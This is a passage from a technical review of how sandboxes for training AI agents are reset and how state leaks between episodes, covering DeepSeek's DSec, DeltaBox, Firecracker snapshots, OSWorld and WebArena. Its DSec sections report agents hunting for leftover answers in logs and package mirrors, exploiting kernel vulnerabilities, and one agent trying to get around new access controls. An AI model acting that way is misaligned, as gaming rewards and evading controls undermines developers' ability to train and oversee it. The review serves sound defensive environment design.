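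Each container or microVM gets its own writable storage, so the platform has no used files to clean. DSec builds the rest of the file system from up to three kinds of read-only layer. The base image holds the operating system and languages such as Python. The *workspace* sits on top of it and holds the task's repository and the software that only this task needs. One or more *toolkits* come next, such as the program that connects the model to its tools.

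Because the layers are separate, DeepSeek can update a toolkit by rebuilding it once, and the platform combines it with the existing workspaces. If each workspace and its toolkits formed a single image, DeepSeek would have to rebuild every image that contained the toolkit. During one week in early 2026, DSec's containers used 11,266 base images and 102,171 workspaces, and the platform supplied 103 toolkits. Mounting the layers also saved time. A test job that replayed recorded tool calls took 45 minutes with mounted layers, compared with 79 minutes when each sandbox unpacked its own archive.

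Many sandboxes read the same layers from storage shared by the whole cluster. Operating systems keep recently read file data in memory, in a *page cache*, to avoid rereading it from disk, and DSec lets microVMs on one machine share a single cached copy of their common layers. In a test, this lowered peak memory use by 40.2%.

This kind of sharing does not pass changes from one sandbox to another. If an agent edits a library in a shared layer, the change stays in that sandbox's writable layer, and other sandboxes continue to read the original, both on disk and in the page cache. If the agent deletes the library, the file system puts a marker in the writable layer that hides the original from that sandbox alone. DeepSeek also stores the shared layers in a read-only format, so ordinary writes cannot change them.

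A bug in the kernel or the storage software could break this separation. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on a model trained on the platform, describes agents exploiting recently disclosed vulnerabilities in kernel components. DSec therefore runs its containers inside virtual machines, which partly protects the physical machine when an agent crashes the containers' shared kernel.

Shared hardware can also affect timing without any file passing between sandboxes. The first sandbox on a machine to read a file may have to wait for the network, while the next one reads it from the local cache. Load from other sandboxes can also slow an agent down. In a test by Huang and colleagues, a chess-playing agent took 45.2% longer per step when other jobs were using half of the machine, or 17.3% longer with DSec's scheduling controls. They did not test whether such delays changed rewards, but the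 delays could affect a task with a strict time limit.

### How a used sandbox becomes a starting point

Normally the writable layer disappears with the sandbox. But when an agent has spent an hour installing software for a new task, the changes in that layer are worth keeping. DeepSeek has agents build training environments inside DSec because people could not build enough of them by hand. At any point, an agent can save the changes on the sandbox's disk with an operation called `pack_diff`. DSec can then restore the saved disk as a new sandbox, and many training episodes can start from it.

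*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes how agents make coding tasks but doesn't name `pack_diff`. The tasks are built from public repositories and coding sessions recorded by employees and partners. One agent checks that the project can run in a container and that a program can verify the result. It then chooses a commit or a moment in a session as the starting point and designs the task. A second agent installs the dependencies, writes the tests and the task description, and tries everything out. It also removes "any traces that could leak the task solution" before packaging the environment as an image layer.

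Several other agents then attempt the task. A separate inspection agent reads their attempts and looks for errors in the environment and for ways to cheat. If it finds a problem, a repair agent changes the task and the checks begin again.

The removal step matters because the builder's disk may contain the answer in several forms. Someone has to run the tests on a correct solution to confirm that they accept it. That run can leave test output in a temporary directory and compiled files in a cache, and both can remain after the builder deletes the solution. If the task comes from a public project, a downloaded package can also contain the finished feature.

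The same report lists what DeepSeek removes before evaluating its coding agents, including Git histories, Python's compiled files, compiled Java archives, and the directories where Go and JavaScript tools keep downloaded packages. This step is separate from building tasks for training. DeepSeek still saw agents looking for exploits after this cleaning. The list is useful because it names specific places, whereas the training reports mention only "traces" and "residual data".

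### Why every descendant inherits the residue

A file left in a cleaned container can affect later episodes in that container until the operator deletes it. A file saved by `pack_diff` is present at the start of every episode that uses the saved environment. If a training run visits the task ten times with eight rollouts each, 80 episodes start with the file, and the next run may use the same environment.

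The spread also changes which rollouts the algorithm compares. Suppose that residue affects 1% of episodes and strikes each one independently. The chance that a group of eight contains at least one affected rollout is then

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7%,

and usually only one of the eight is affected. If the residue comes instead from 1% of the saved environments, each used equally often, the share of affected episodes is still 1%. But now 1% of the groups are affected, and all eight rollouts in them start with the same leftover.

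If only some rollouts in an affected group find the leftover, the algorithm may reinforce searching the disk, as with an answer on a shared server. This can happen again each time the task is repeated. A leftover that appears at random in one rollout can also raise a reward, but the model has less chance to learn that searching for it is rewarded.

Resetting the environment doesn't remove the fault, because DSec restores the saved disk exactly, including the fault. Shadow grading would also miss it if the second container came from the same saved environment, because a leftover that changes the first verdict would probably change the second in the same way. Amazon had a similar problem with the container that was faulty before its first use, but that fault was limited to one container.

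Layers can spread a mistake beyond a single task, because a leftover in a toolkit reaches every task that uses the toolkit. A leftover in a workspace reaches only the episodes of one task. During the week that Huang and colleagues measured, the microVMs' 53,590 workspaces sat on only two base images. An agent could also start from a saved environment, add to it and save the result, which would inherit the original's leftovers.

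A fault that is always present is easier to find than one that appears briefly in a single container, because an inspector can examine the environment once, before training. Repairing the layer protects every later episode but does not undo what the model learned from earlier ones, so the inspection is much more useful before the environment's first use than after it.

### Separate accounts and the removal of build data

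Huang and colleagues describe two measures to stop information passing from the builder to the agent in training. Builders and training agents use separate accounts. DeepSeek also removes data left from the build before it packs the writable layer, to keep reference answers out of the image.

The two measures protect different things. Separate accounts can stop a training agent from opening a builder's sandbox or using the builder's credentials. They cannot protect an answer that the builder left in the image, because the training agent receives the image by design. File permissions inside the sandbox might hide the answer if the accounts are users of the sandbox's operating system. But the paper doesn't specify whether they are, and its example session starts as root, which ordinary file permissions don't restrict.

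Most of the protection therefore comes from removing material that might give the answer away. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, an agent does this for coding tasks, so how thorough the removal is depends on the model's judgment of what might reveal the answer. The later trial attempts are a useful check, since an agent that finds the answer will probably leave signs of this in its record. They are less useful against a leftover that today's model overlooks but a later model finds. Neither report gives the number of environments in which an inspector found a leaked answer.

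DeepSeek also has internal rules that packed environments must follow, and a platform that checks their quality. Huang and colleagues say the rules are meant to limit the load on shared infrastructure, but they do not describe what the platform checks for.

### Agents that searched for leftover answers

Agents in DSec searched for leftovers in the platform's own files, including the helper program's logs. Huang and colleagues explain that the helper records output so that the training software can collect it later. If a setup or grading command printed an expected result, the log could contain it.

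A new sandbox normally starts with a new log, so an agent could find only what the platform had written during that agent's episode. Saved environments might be an exception. If `pack_diff` saved the builder's log and nobody removed it, a training agent could read how the builder had made and tested the task. This possibility follows from the design, but neither report describes a case of it.

DeepSeek responded with access controls. The kernel now blocks the agent's processes, even those running as root, from the platform's logs and private channels. The training software also restricts which outside services each task can reach, and can change the list between stages of the task. This second control matters because agents had also looked for finished solutions outside the sandbox. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* lists answers obtained from package mirrors among the observed exploits.

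Blocking access to a file can work as well as deleting it, as long as the grader does not use the file either and the block holds. After DeepSeek introduced the file controls, one agent tried to get around them and damaged a file system so badly that it shut down. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the controls address only part of the problem.

The DSec paper does not report how often agents searched for answers, whether any agent found one in the logs, how often residue remained in any kind of environment, or how many episodes it affected. The experiments cover image loading, layers, memory and processor scheduling. They do not test the cleanup after function calls or the part of the platform that contains `pack_diff` and the access controls.

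We therefore cannot tell whether DSec's rate of wrong rewards is higher or lower than the rate Yan and colleagues measured at Amazon. DSec's scale does not settle this either, because a false pass causes no error message, so a platform can run smoothly for millions of episodes while some rewards are wrong.

### What other developers disclose

Other developers have published less about reuse, often in ambiguous terms. The clearest account is in *Kimi-Dev* (2025), a report on an earlier coding model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It describes sandboxes that follow an "ephemeral, use-and-destroy paradigm", with more than 10,000 running at once and over 25,000 images. Destroying each sandbox after use prevents changes in its writable layer from carrying over to later runs, but changes to the image or a shared server could still carry over.

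*LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a system for training coding agents that runs every attempt in a fresh sandbox. The system hides the repository's history while the agent works and restores it if the tests need it. However, the tests run in the same sandbox as the agent, so whatever the agent installed or left running may still be there during grading. Amazon uses a second container to separate the agent's work from grading.

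The summary of *Kimi K3* (2026), on Moonshot's newer model, mentions training with "persistent rollout and sandbox states" over contexts of up to a million tokens. This need not conflict with Moonshot's earlier policy, since a long episode has to keep its files while the model is generating text or training is paused. The summary's use of "persistent" does not establish whether any of that state reaches a different episode, which is what matters for a reset.

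Kimi K3's environments run on AgentENV, a platform that became open source in July 2026, according to Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. AgentENV resembles DSec in several ways. The project's own description, kvcache-ai's *AgentENV*, mentions 1.5 million images in production, which machines load on demand. DeepSeek has published some of DSec's storage software in the same project. Kimi K3's training used 51 million microVM sandboxes, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. That total suggests that Moonshot creates sandboxes freely, but it does not show how many began from a clean image and how many from another sandbox's saved state.

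AgentENV can do both. AI Engineering's *Kimi K3 Technical Report Clearly explained* describes operations that pause a sandbox, save a snapshot of it, and *fork* it, which creates a second sandbox with the exact state of the first while the original keeps running. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), which proposes a faster way to fork containers, explains that AgentENV creates the copy by writing the virtual machine's memory to storage and reading it back, so the fork also inherits running programs.

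AI Engineering gives grading as one use of a fork, because the tests can then run without side effects on the agent's own sandbox. But a fork does less to protect the grader from the agent, because it also copies any background processes the agent left running and any test tools it altered. Moving only the agent's patch into a clean container, as Amazon does, avoids most of this problem, but this method can't grade tasks whose result is a running service or a changed system setting.

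*KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes a single system that manages tens of thousands of isolated containers from "creation" to "reclamation". Reclaiming a container could mean deleting it or returning it to a pool, in which case changes from one episode could remain in a later one.

*GLM-5* (2026) describes in detail how its developers built more than 10,000 software-engineering environments in nine programming languages. Its sections on training agents and building environments do not specify whether a container serves more than one episode. The developers record the cause of each failure and exclude rollouts that failed because the environment crashed. If more than half of a group's rollouts are still valid, they repeat valid ones to fill the gaps; otherwise they drop the group.

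DeepSeek instead counts a rollout as a failure if the agent crashes its own environment. This teaches the agent not to break things, but it could penalize a rollout for a crash caused by something an earlier job left behind. The rule in *GLM-5* would avoid that mistake but would sometimes excuse an agent that did cause the crash. Neither rule detects residue that changes the verdict without crashing the environment.

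## DeltaBox and Firecracker: restoring a copy-on-write snapshot

The main weakness of cleaning is that Sandman's check has to find each change before it can undo it. Restoring a snapshot avoids this by returning everything the snapshot contains to its saved state, whatever the agent changed. Engineers can easily overlook that state may still leak from one episode into the next if the snapshot already contained residue, if the agent changed something the snapshot doesn't cover, or if the system restores files and memory from different moments. Exact restoration also causes a problem when many environments start from one snapshot, because values that should be unique are then the same in all of them.

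### What discarding a layer restores

With copy-on-write, file snapshots take little time and storage. For example, suppose a container's base image holds a broken source file, `dates.py`, and its test, `test_dates.py`. If the agent fixes the source file, deletes the test and writes `notes.txt`, all three changes go into the writable upper layer.

| | `dates.py` | `test_dates.py` | `notes.txt` |
|---|---|---|---|
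| Base image | Broken version | Present | Absent |
| Upper layer | Fixed copy | Deletion marker | Present |
| What the agent sees | Fixed version | Absent | Present |
| After discarding the upper layer | Broken version | Present | Absent |

The test comes back because the agent's deletion only added a marker that hid it.

To save a snapshot partway through an episode, the system makes the current upper layer read-only and puts an empty one on top. Later changes go into the new layer, and discarding it returns the container to the snapshot, where `dates.py` is fixed and `notes.txt` exists. This is the correct state for an agent retrying its last step, but the wrong one for starting a new episode.

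### Why files and memory have to match

Rolling back files does not change running programs. Suppose a test server loads the fixed `dates.py` during the first attempt at this task and keeps running into the second. Between attempts, the operator discards the upper layer, which restores the broken file on disk. The server still has the fixed code in memory, so the second agent's tests can pass even if that agent fixes nothing.

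The opposite mismatch occurs when an older process is restored with newer files. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen in its own system, which restores sandboxes after crashes. An agent writes "a" to a file in one turn and appends "b" in the next. If the system restores the file from after the second turn but the agent's memory from before it, the agent appends "b" again and the file reads "abb". Crab prevents this by replaying the model's recorded replies to the restored agent until it catches up, without rerunning the commands.

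A memory snapshot saves the running programs along with their variables, loaded code and open files. Firecracker, Amazon's open-source microVM software, writes one file for the machine's memory and another for the state of its virtual hardware. It loads the memory file copy-on-write, so several restored machines can share the file without changing one another's memory. The snapshot doesn't include the disk files, so the user has to save the disk at the same moment as the memory and supply a matching copy at every restore.

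Wu, Chang and colleagues measured what happens when a system restores only part of the state. For each of three agents, they chose 100 tasks that the agent could solve, replayed its recorded actions and crashed the sandbox once at a random point. They counted a recovery as correct if the finished task still passed the benchmark's own test.

| State restored | Claude Code on Terminal-Bench | iFlow on Terminal-Bench | SWE-agent on SWE-bench |
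|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Conversation, files and processes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Many of Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks depend on a program running in the background, and its tests run in the agent's own sandbox. SWE-bench grades a patch, so a snapshot of the files is enough. An operator who trains only on code repair could therefore save the disk but not memory and lose little.

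These percentages measure missing state, so they would reveal an extra file left by an earlier episode only if it made the task fail. Replayed agents also can't react to what they find. In a smaller trial on 50 tasks, restoring conversation and files worked for 48% of replays but only 34% of runs with a live model. Wu, Chang and colleagues explain that a live agent may notice that something is missing and make further changes while trying to repair it.

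In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked more directly for mismatched states. They ran 347 tasks on each of five agent systems, restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run, and used a set of AI agents to find mismatches that could change the task's outcome. In a manual check, the method's precision was 98.7%. Two of the systems, Cline and Hermes, can restore saved project files without returning the conversation to the same point. The files and conversation did not match in 249 of 347 runs with Cline and 240 with Hermes.

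E2B, a commercial sandbox service built on Firecracker, briefly pauses the machine to save its files and memory together. Wu, Li and colleagues found no missing or inconsistent state inside E2B's sandboxes in any of the 347 runs. If the runs are independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such faults at a random checkpoint is about 0.9%. This result is the best public evidence that whole-machine snapshots work as intended, though it covers only state that the method classified as relevant to the task.

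The same study found that 175 of the 347 E2B runs went differently when the agent continued again from the same snapshot. Training depends on this kind of variation, so it isn't a reset fault, but it prevents an operator from testing a snapshot by rerunning the agent and comparing the results.

### How DeltaBox saves and restores the pair

DeltaBox, an experimental sandbox from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei, is meant to make paired snapshots fast enough to take after every action. Its two uses are tree search, in which an agent tries a step, backs up and tries another, and reinforcement learning, in which many rollouts start from one prepared state.

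The standard Linux layered file system fixes its set of layers when it is mounted, and the operator can't remount it while a program has files open. DeltaBox can switch layers while the file system is in use. The standard file system also copies a whole file into the upper layer when a program changes one line, even if the file is large. DeltaBox copies only the affected 4-kilobyte blocks and shares the rest with the original.

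A checkpoint begins when the agent's process has finished an action and is not partway through writing a file. The process then forks. Linux creates a second process, and the two share each memory page until one of them changes it. DeltaBox freezes the new process as a template, makes the current upper layer read-only and adds an empty one. In the background, a tool called CRIU writes the process's memory to disk as a fallback.

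To restore a snapshot, DeltaBox kills the current process, switches back to the saved layers and forks the template. The new process waits for a command, which DeltaBox sends only after both the files and the memory are in place. If the original process had other threads or child processes running at the checkpoint, a fork would not copy them properly, so DeltaBox uses the CRIU copy instead.

Killing the old process matters even when the files are rolled back correctly. A program that had `notes.txt` open when DeltaBox discarded the file's layer could keep reading its contents, even though the file would no longer appear in any directory.

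The developers compared DeltaBox with their own installations of E2B and CubeSandbox, a similar system from Tencent, on recorded searches through SWE-bench tasks.

| System | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 424.7 ms |

When DeltaBox had discarded a template to save memory, restoring from the CRIU copy took 9.29 ms. Saving did not delay the agent on average, because it happened while the agent was waiting for the model.

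For reinforcement learning, DeltaBox can fork up to 64 rollouts from one template at 0.55 to 5.1 ms each. *DeltaBox* estimates how much this would help a trainer that waits for every sandbox before it starts, using

share of time the graphics processors are busy = (T(generation) + T(training)) / (T(sandboxes) + T(generation) + T(training)).

With 16 or 64 rollouts and a 7-billion-parameter model, the result is 95–97% for DeltaBox, 66–67% for E2B and 47–57% for CubeSandbox. The developers measured the individual times but did not run the full training. The benefit would be smaller for a trainer like Amazon's, which keeps working while it waits for environments.

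### What the correctness tests covered

Besides measuring speed, the developers ran 61 checks on the file system, all of which passed. These included whether files and directories behaved correctly after a layer switch, whether programs with old or deleted files open got the right contents, and whether copied files were intact. In the rollout experiment, the source filled 64 mebibytes of memory, and every new process read back and verified the memory it had inherited.

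These tests cover files and memory separately. The paper argues that a mismatch between them would break a search, but it reports no test that restores a complete sandbox and compares both with the saved state. The claim that they always match therefore depends mainly on the design. The process is idle at the checkpoint and cannot act until the restore is complete, which is a good reason to expect a match but doesn't prove one. The paper also doesn't compare rewards from restored and fresh sandboxes, which Amazon did with shadow grading.

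### Snapshots taken too late

Even a perfect restore brings back whatever was there when the checkpoint was saved. So when DeltaBox has to run tests in the middle of a search, it saves a checkpoint first. It then runs the tests, records the result and restores the checkpoint, which removes the compiled Python files and test caches that the tests left in the repository.

A snapshot taken after someone tests a task's solution can contain that solution. Suppose an operator tries the correct fix for the `dates.py` task, puts the broken file back and then takes a snapshot of disk and memory. As with DeepSeek's `pack_diff`, the disk may still hold a compiled copy of the fix. The snapshot also saves memory, where a test server may still have the fix loaded. None of the 61 checks would detect this, because the restore is working correctly.

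Memory is harder to inspect than a disk, because a search through the files won't find a solution that exists only as a variable in a running process. Starting the test server after restoring the file system is safer, but loses some of the time the memory snapshot would have saved.

This failure follows from how snapshots work, but neither *DeltaBox* nor DeepSeek's reports describe it happening in training. The closest observed example is the Amazon container whose fault became part of its baseline.

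### State outside the snapshot

A DeltaBox snapshot covers less than a whole-machine snapshot. Its rollouts run as separate processes inside one microVM, each with a private view of the task repository. They share the kernel, the network proxy and all files outside the repository, and DeltaBox does not save or restore any of these.

A rollout that writes its solution to a shared temporary directory could therefore leave it where other rollouts can read it, even if DeltaBox later restores the repository perfectly. Tests that write temporary files outside the repository would have the same effect. The paper reports no such leak, but the boundary it describes would allow one. E2B and CubeSandbox would avoid this by giving each rollout its own machine, which is partly why they are slower.

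Even a whole-machine snapshot might not include a host directory mounted into the sandbox. If a task asks the agent to train a small classifier and save it to a mounted data volume, the next agent may find a finished classifier there. Changes to remote services can persist in the same way. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that corrects a database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring the sandbox removes the report but not the corrections to the database. In training, the next agent would find the database already corrected and could pass without doing anything.

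Wu, Li and colleagues did find mismatches with the outside world in 55 of the 241 Terminal-Bench runs on E2B, where the restored state depended on something outside the sandbox that had changed since the save. They found none in the other 106 runs. These were agent benchmarks rather than training, and the study does not report how many of the mismatches would have changed a score. Still, a snapshot with no detected internal faults can fail to match its surroundings fairly often.

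One remedy is to record how to undo each change the agent makes outside the sandbox. Guo and colleagues' system, Planarian, sends database requests through a proxy that keeps the original values of any rows the agent changes. When the agent rolls back, Planarian restores the sandbox and then puts those values back. In their tests on system and database administration, this added 1% to 3% to task time.

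This works only for requests that go through the proxy, and only if the service offers some way to reverse them. In parallel training, another rollout could also read the changed row before Planarian restores it. Giving each rollout its own small database is simpler where the task allows it.

Changing when the snapshot is taken does not solve the problem. Wu, Li and colleagues built 96 workflows with lasting outside effects, such as payments, and interrupted each one between performing the action and recording it. Recovery went wrong in 90 cases when the action came first, typically by repeating it, and in 93 when the record came first, typically by skipping an action that had never happened.

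Restoring a sandbox can also bring back permissions that have expired or been used up. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) cites ACRFence, a system that treats this as a class of attack called "Authority Resurrection" and stores a record of irreversible actions outside the snapshot. For a training task, the practical danger is that a single-use token works when the operator prepares the environment, then fails in every rollout started from it.

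### Clones that share too much

When a trainer compares eight rollouts, they should all start from the same files and memory, so identical clones are mostly suitable. But some values should differ between clones. AWS's *Working with snapshots*, the documentation for an Amazon service that starts microVMs from Firecracker snapshots, warns that any ID, secret or random seed created before the snapshot will be the same in every machine started from it.

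Duplicate identifiers can leak results between rollouts even when each rollout's own files are separate. Suppose a test program chooses a run ID when it starts, and the operator takes the snapshot afterwards. All eight clones then upload their results to shared storage under the same name. If a successful rollout overwrites a failed rollout's results before the trainer reads them, the trainer gives the failed rollout a reward of 1.

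Repeated random numbers can also hide bugs. Imagine a grader that tries random inputs and catches a certain bug a quarter of the time. If eight patches have this bug and each grader draws its own inputs, the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 90%.

If all eight graders start from the same saved generator and draw the same inputs, the chance of catching the bug is only 25%. Later rollouts from that snapshot would get those inputs again, so the graders would keep missing any bug they missed the first time, and the model could learn to produce it.

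Both examples follow from the design. The duplication is well documented, but neither AWS nor the Firecracker project reports a case where it changed a training reward.

Random numbers from the Linux kernel are mostly safe. Firecracker's *random for clones* explains that the kernel mixes in timing data and, on suitable processors, output from a hardware generator, so clones get different results. Firecracker 1.8.0 also added a virtual device, VMGenID, on machines with x86-64 processors. It holds a random 128-bit number that changes at every restore, and Linux 5.18 and later reseeds its generator when the number changes. The slides for *#snapsafety*, a 2024 FOSDEM talk by Amazon engineers, describe this mechanism as "slightly racy", because the kernel handles the notification after the machine has resumed, and a program might request random numbers before then.

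The larger gap is in ordinary programs. Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones* addresses only the kernel's own interfaces and warns that programs that keep their own random state can still repeat values after a restore. Python's `random` module, for example, keeps its generator in the program's memory. Chalios (2022), an engineer at Amazon, noted that such generators and stored IDs stay identical after cloning even when the kernel has reseeded. Linux can now notify programs of a restore, but each program must be written to respond.

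VMGenID wouldn't help with DeltaBox's forks, because the virtual machine keeps running and its generation ID never changes. The kernel's random number generator keeps advancing, so programs that use it don't get repeated values. But a generator held in the template's memory, such as NumPy's, would start in the same state in each new process unless the program reseeded it after the fork.

AWS offers several remedies. Developers can create unique values after the machine starts, use libraries that take their randomness from the kernel, and install a patched version of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. For values that already exist, AWS provides a `/run` hook, code that runs when a new machine starts and can replace them. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) proposed a more protective approach, MADV_WIPEONSUSPEND, which lets a program mark sensitive memory to be erased before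 the snapshot. All of these require someone to know which values must differ. That is difficult for a training system with thousands of task images, which may contain programs the operator has never examined.

A program restored from a snapshot may also try to use a connection that the server closed long ago, and Firecracker's *snapshot support* does not guarantee that a machine's network will still work after it resumes. If the first package download in a rollout fails for this reason, the agent may spend several turns on a fault unrelated to its task. AWS's own libraries usually reconnect automatically, but other programs have to check their connections themselves. DeltaBox avoids the problem for calls to the model by keeping those connections in its proxy, outside the saved process.

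Saved times can also cause errors after a restore. If a test program recorded its start time before the snapshot, it may count the days the snapshot spent in storage as part of the test and immediately report a timeout. Wu, Li and colleagues found that agents' saved state often depends on the time in a less obvious way. Of the 1,357 references to outside circumstances in their runs, the most common was the word "now", with 222 uses. An agent that saved only the word will take "now" to mean the time of the restore, which can change what it does next. The researchers recommend saving the exact value instead.

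## OSWorld and WebArena: virtual machines and web servers used for many tasks

OSWorld and WebArena are environments for agents that use ordinary software, OSWorld through a desktop and WebArena through a web browser. An OSWorld agent mostly changes things inside a virtual machine, which the operator can restore from a snapshot. A WebArena agent changes the database of a shop, forum or code-hosting site that many other tasks also use, and those changes remain after the agent's browser closes. There appears to be no published figure for how often an incomplete reset has changed a score in either environment.

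### OSWorld from 2024 to 2026

*OSWorld*, from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, has 369 tasks on real desktop software and another 43 on Windows. In a typical task, the agent must edit a document or change a browser setting, and a script then inspects the machine to determine the reward. The first version, released in April 2024, ran in VMware on the user's computer. Later that year the lab added a Docker version, in which each container runs a complete virtual machine, so one server could hold 8 or even 16 desktops.

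In July 2025 XLANG Lab replaced the original OSWorld tasks with OSWorld-Verified. According to the lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), about ten people spent roughly two months fixing some 300 reported problems. The lab also moved its own evaluations to Amazon's cloud, where up to 50 desktops run at once and an evaluation takes minutes instead of more than ten hours. The revised tasks still run on VMware and Docker.

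*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a separate set of 108 much longer tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. It keeps the virtual machines and adds 31 websites that the operator hosts, including an email service and a bank. Its resets therefore have to cover web servers as well as desktops.

### A reset, step by step

Each OSWorld task begins with a call to `reset`. OSWorld's *DesktopEnv Interface Documentation* says this function returns the machine to a saved state, then runs the task's setup commands and takes a first screenshot for the agent.

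How the machine returns to its saved state depends on where it runs. VMware reverts the existing machine to a snapshot named `init_state`. On Amazon's cloud, the saved state is a machine image, and a reset normally starts a new machine from that image and deletes the old one. With Docker, the system can discard the container and start the virtual machine again from its original disk file. This gives a clean desktop only if the previous machine could not write to that file.

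The setup commands turn this common starting point into a particular task, for example by copying a spreadsheet to the desktop, opening it and placing the cursor in a certain cell. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) includes open applications and window layout in the initial state, along with files, because an agent that works from screenshots may act differently if another window is in front.

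Setup adds what a task needs but generally doesn't remove what an earlier task left. If an agent edits `budget.xlsx` and saves a second copy as `budget-final.xlsx`, the next setup can overwrite the first file, but it won't delete the second unless it includes a command to do so. OSWorld relies on reverting the virtual machine to remove such leftover files.

### Deciding that a machine is unused

OSWorld does not revert a machine that it classifies as still unused. This saves a good deal of time on a cloud service, where reverting a new machine would mean deleting it and waiting for an identical one. OSWorld is documented as providing a "known clean state for each task", but the documentation does not include the rule for classifying a machine as unused.

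A safe rule for deciding whether a machine has been used must count more than the agent's actions. Setup commands count even if the agent never acts. Setup that fails halfway also counts, because a second try would otherwise run on top of the files and windows left by the first. Grading can change the machine too, since some OSWorld tasks run extra commands before scoring, for example to save an open file.

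A new training program may also have no record that a machine was used before. A VMware machine is a set of files on the operator's disk, so changes from an earlier run are still there when the new program opens it. If the program assumes that every machine it opens is new, it will skip the reversion needed to remove those changes. It is safer to treat an existing VMware machine as used until the program has reverted it, and to treat a cloud machine as unused only if the program has just created it.

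Reverting the virtual machine unnecessarily wastes time, but skipping a needed reversion leaves the whole desktop as the previous task left it, including files, browser logins, application settings and running programs. One sample task in OSWorld's documentation is to clear the rubbish bin, and its list of setup commands is empty. If the system skipped the reversion after a successful attempt, the next agent would find the bin already empty, and a grader that checked only for an empty bin would reward the agent for doing nothing.

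Neither the documentation nor the lab's account of the 300 fixes reports a case in which OSWorld wrongly judged a machine to be unused.

### When a clean machine still starts wrongly

Reverting the machine does not guarantee the right starting state, because setup can fail even on a clean desktop. In one OSWorld task, the agent has to copy a screenshot to the cursor's position in a document. Setup places the cursor by pressing the down key eight times, which works only if the word processor has finished loading. If it hasn't, the cursor ends up somewhere else and the agent starts a different task from the one the grader checks.

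XLANG Lab found such setup failures in multiple tasks and changed the command that opens files so that it waits for the program. The problem was worse on new cloud machines, which fetched their disk contents only as programs read them, so LibreOffice took a minute to open on its first launch. To shorten this delay, the lab reduced the machine image from 50 to 25 gigabytes and adjusted the disk settings. A fresh machine could therefore be less reliable for a timing-sensitive task than one on which someone had already opened the program.

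OSWorld caches downloaded task files and reference answers on the host, outside the virtual machine, so reverting the machine doesn't clear them. The documentation warns that if someone changes a task file without renaming it, the system may keep using the old copy. An operator who corrects a reference answer could therefore keep grading against the mistaken one.

The original OSWorld also sent agents to live websites, which a virtual machine snapshot cannot restore. Speedtest.net removed an export function that a task depended on, and other sites began to block automated visitors. XLANG Lab replaced some sites and loosened some checks. Operators who host the websites themselves avoid these changes, but they must also reset the sites.

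### Why a new browser does not reset a shop

WebArena has used self-hosted sites from the start. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) lists six: a shop, the shop's administration pages, a Reddit-like forum, a copy of the code-hosting service GitLab, an encyclopedia and a map. Each site runs in a Docker container on a server, and each of the 812 tasks uses one or more of them.

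Opening a new browser gives the agent new tabs and an empty set of cookies, the small records that websites use to recognize a visitor, but it doesn't reset the sites' databases, which hold orders, posts and code repositories. An agent that logs in to the same account as earlier agents can therefore see what they did there. The server usually stores a logged-in customer's shopping cart too, so an unfinished purchase can also carry over.

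WebArena's setup guide, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, an index of research software, tells users to reset the sites after evaluating all 812 tasks. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024), which describes a common interface for several web benchmarks, requires a reset before each new agent's evaluation. Both rules give every agent the same starting point for the whole set, but tasks within the set can start from different states, since by the last task the sites may contain changes from the previous 811.

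To reset a site, the operator removes its container and starts a new one from the original image. Restarting the existing container does not reset the site, because Docker keeps a stopped container's writable layer, including the database. Some sites also need configuring after the new container starts. ServiceNow, a software company that maintains a revised version of WebArena, provides a command for the shop's administration pages that initializes the shop software with the site's address.

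### An order and a post that outlast their tasks

Suppose the shop's test account begins with one recent order, for $36.20. One task asks the agent to buy a lamp for $24.99, and a later task asks for the total of the latest order. The second task has a fixed reference answer of $36.20, based on the original database. Without a reset between the tasks, an agent that reads the page correctly will answer $24.99 and fail if the lamp purchase succeeded, but it can pass if the purchase failed.

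The second agent's score therefore depends on how well the first one did. A better agent completes more purchases, so it will spoil more of the later questions about orders. This could make the difference between a strong agent and a weak one look smaller than it is.

Residue can also produce a false pass. According to *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026), WebArena grades questions by comparing the agent's answer with a reference, and grades actions with a program that inspects the final state of the site or its database. If a task asks for a forum post with a certain title and an earlier attempt already published one, a program that checks only for that title will pass the current agent even if it posted nothing.

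This would be particularly harmful in training. Suppose a model attempts the posting task eight times in a row on the same forum, and only the fourth attempt really succeeds. On a clean forum, the fourth attempt would receive +2.65 as the only success, and each of the others would receive −0.38. On the shared forum, the last four would also pass because the fourth attempt's post is still there. Each of the five passing attempts would then receive +0.77, and each of the first three would receive −1.29. The model would learn less from the real success and also learn to repeat four failures.

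In GitLab, leftover data can cause the opposite error, making an agent fail even if it does everything correctly. If an earlier agent created a project with the name that a later task specifies, GitLab will not create a second one under the same account.

These examples follow from how the sites and graders work, and their prices and outcomes are invented.

### What researchers have reported

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025), a paper on using models to judge agents' work, describes missing resets as a known problem in WebArena and in VisualWebArena, a version with tasks that involve images. The configuration files tie tasks to particular Docker containers, which makes it hard to reset the sites or run several copies. The paper warns of "potential state leakage across tasks" and traces faults in previously published trajectories to incomplete browser resets, in which cookies and session data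 were not renewed between episodes.

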